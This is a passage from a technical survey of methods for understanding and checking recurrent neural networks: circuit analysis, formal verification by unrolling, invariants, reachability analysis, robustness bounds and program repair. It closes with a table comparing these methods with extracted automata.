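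Circuit analysis takes a lot of work and may still be incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels or explain what makes the network switch from one box to another.

A circuit can also reproduce what a network does well and leave out its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transformers. In one task, GPT-2 small has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Under one standard test, four circuits for this task made the same choice as the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. Because there are only two names, a circuit that disagrees with a wrong answer gives the right one. Such a circuit can't help explain the model's error, just as a correct two-state automaton extracted from the faulty even-*a* network can't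 help explain that network's errors.

When Zhang and colleagues added omitted components to one circuit, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 14 to 75 per cent, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. There appears to be no comparable test on a recurrent network's circuits.

### Proving a property by unrolling

Formal verification uses the weights to prove that a property holds for every input in a given set, or to find an input that breaks it. The simplest approach is to unroll the network by making one copy of the recurrent layer for each time step and feeding the output of each copy into the next. This gives an ordinary network without a loop, which existing verification tools can analyse.

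Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, checked a property of a network with 16 hidden units that pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. They used ReLU units, whose output consists of two straight pieces, so they could translate the network exactly into linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. They then checked whether the pendulum leans no more than a chosen angle to the left after $n$ steps, for $n$ up to eight.

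The solver found a counterexample for three steps and an angle of π/70 (about 2.6 degrees). The pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the network pushes it left three times in a row instead of correcting the fall. Akintunde and colleagues suggested retraining the network and checking it again, but did not do so. They replaced the pendulum's physics with an approximation, so a developer should replay the counterexample in the original simulator.

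Verification is more useful here than for the even-*a* network. It is easy to run all eight three-letter strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, but the pendulum can start from infinitely many combinations of angle and speed.

Unrolling takes more computation as sequences grow. A network with $n$ memory units needs $(t-1)n$ extra units for $t$ steps, and the worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Each proof also covers only the chosen number of steps.

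### Invariants and reachable states

An invariant is a statement about the hidden state that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use invariants to avoid unrolling. Their example is a network with one memory unit, which starts at 0 and is updated by

$$h_t = \max(0,\; h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

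Every input lies between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output, which equals $h_t$, can reach 16 within five steps. The invariant is that the memory is at most $3(t-1)$ before step $t$. This is true before the first step, when the memory is 0. If it is true before step $t$, the new value is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, so it is also true before the next step. The output is therefore at most 15 through step five.

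The verification tool needs only one copy of the network, with an extra input for the time. However, any violation it finds may be spurious, because the invariant can allow memory values that the network never reaches. The method then has to find a tighter invariant. Jacoby and colleagues report that the method was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling on speaker recognition networks. They leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

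A loop in an extracted automaton suggests how the network treats arbitrarily long strings, and an invariant could also prove it. Suppose a developer finds a region around the hidden states of state 2 in the even-*a* network and proves that reading *a* or *b* at any point in the region leads back into it. If the network also accepts at every point in the region, it must accept every string that begins with *aa*, however long. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested each faulty flow on 100 strings and did not attempt such a proof. Anselmi's proof for networks that add binary numbers uses regions in the same way, but to show that a network is correct.

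*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) combines invariants with a calculation of all the hidden states that a network can reach. The network in the paper has seven state neurons and runs for 110 steps. It receives a noisy signal for 50 of them and must then classify the signal as positive or negative, much as people in experiments judge the direction of moving dots.

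The method starts with a region of possible hidden states and computes where the network maps it. Each ReLU unit can cut a region in two, so with seven units one region may become $2^7 = 128$ after a single step. To limit this growth, Zhang and colleagues merged neighbouring regions, which can add states that the network cannot reach. Alternatively, they looked for a region that the network never leaves.

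They checked 30 ranges of signal strength, with a limit of 100 minutes for each. Following the regions without merging or invariants settled 23 of them, merging settled 25, and invariants settled 27. The network broke the rule in three ranges, all centred on the weakest positive signal. Whether this is a fault depends on how faint a signal the network should detect. The result shows where the network fails, but not which state or weight causes the failure.

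Most of the networks in the extraction experiments would be hard to verify in this way. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) explains that reachability methods are generally limited to ReLU and other piecewise linear activation functions. Standard LSTMs and GRUs use smooth activation functions.

### Small changes to one input

A narrower property is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the network's answer. The only specification it needs is one labelled input and a limit on the size of the changes. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) proves it for Elman-type networks with ReLU or tanh by calculating upper and lower bounds on the score of each class. If the lower bound for the right class is above the upper bound for every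 other class, the answer cannot change.

The bounds grow looser with every step. For example, if a ReLU unit's input can lie anywhere between −0.04 and 0.09, the straight line that bounds its output from above gives 0.028 for an input of 0, where the true output is 0. The recurrent layer carries this gap into the next step, which adds more. Lin and Hong therefore split the range at zero and treat the two halves separately, which makes the bounds for that unit exact.

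In their illustration, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival scores at most 0.21, so the first attempt does not prove robustness. After the split, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19 in one half, and at least 0.27 and at most 0.17 in the other, which proves robustness. Each split doubles the work, so they split only the units that seem to matter most. On sequences made from images and pen strokes, this let them verify more inputs.

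The network may be robust even if the method fails to prove it. A successful proof covers only small changes to the input, and for symbols such as *a* and *b* there may be no meaningful small change.

### Faults in the program and the training run

Some faults prevent a network from learning a rule at all. One of them, the vanishing gradient, particularly affects recurrent networks. Training sends an error signal back through every step, and each step multiplies it by a matrix like $J_{\text{rec}}$. If the signal shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step, less than 0.003 per cent of it remains after 100 steps, so the network learns almost nothing from the beginning of a long sequence. A developer can detect this by recording the size of the gradient at each step. An extracted automaton would at most show that the network ignores early symbols.

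*Semantic-Based Neural Network Repair* (2023) presents a tool for an earlier stage, when a model does not run because its layers do not fit together. The tool uses a formal description of nearly all TensorFlow layers, including the conditions that each layer's inputs and settings must meet. When a model breaks a condition, the tool searches for the smallest set of changes that makes the model valid. In one example, it replaces a layer for three-dimensional data with the two-dimensional version because the preceding layer produces two-dimensional data.

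The tool repaired 93.75 per cent of a collection of real bugs in an average of three minutes and 40 seconds. These figures combine all kinds of layers, so they do not show how well the tool works on recurrent ones. A repair counts as successful if TensorFlow no longer reports an error, whether or not the model then learns well. The tool does not address faults in the data or the training process, including vanishing gradients. It would also find nothing wrong with the program behind the even-*a* network, which runs without an error even though the network learns the wrong rule.

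### The methods compared

The table compares these methods with extracted automata. The last column gives the largest recurrent network among the cases described so far, or the kind of network where size is not a useful measure.

| Method | What it needs | What it can point to | Guarantee | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted automata | Runs of the network, often its hidden states; a specification or a person to judge | An input, a state or a loop; training examples if the developer keeps a record of their states, as in RNNRepair | An error is certain once the network repeats it; a clean result is at best statistical | Two layers of 500 units for full automata; 2,048 units for abstract states alone |
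| Fixed-point analysis | Weights and typical inputs | A region of hidden states, or a word that moves the network between regions | None; the linear approximation holds only near each fixed point | A GRU with a vocabulary of 90,000 words |
| Circuit analysis | Weights and many hours of expert work | A group of units or weights | None; experiments that change the units can support the explanation | 96 channels, or 9,600 values on a 10 × 10 board |
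| Unrolling | Weights and a specification | An input | Exact for the chosen number of steps | 16 units over 8 steps |
| Invariants and reachable states | Weights and a specification | An input or a range of inputs | A proof if the method succeeds; it may also end without an answer | 7 units over 110 steps |
| Robustness bounds | Weights, a labelled input and a limit on changes | An input whose answer may be fragile | A proof for small changes to that input, or no answer | Elman-type networks for images and pen strokes |
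| Repair of the model's program | Source code | A layer or setting, and so a line of code | The repaired model runs; it may not learn well | TensorFlow models of many kinds |
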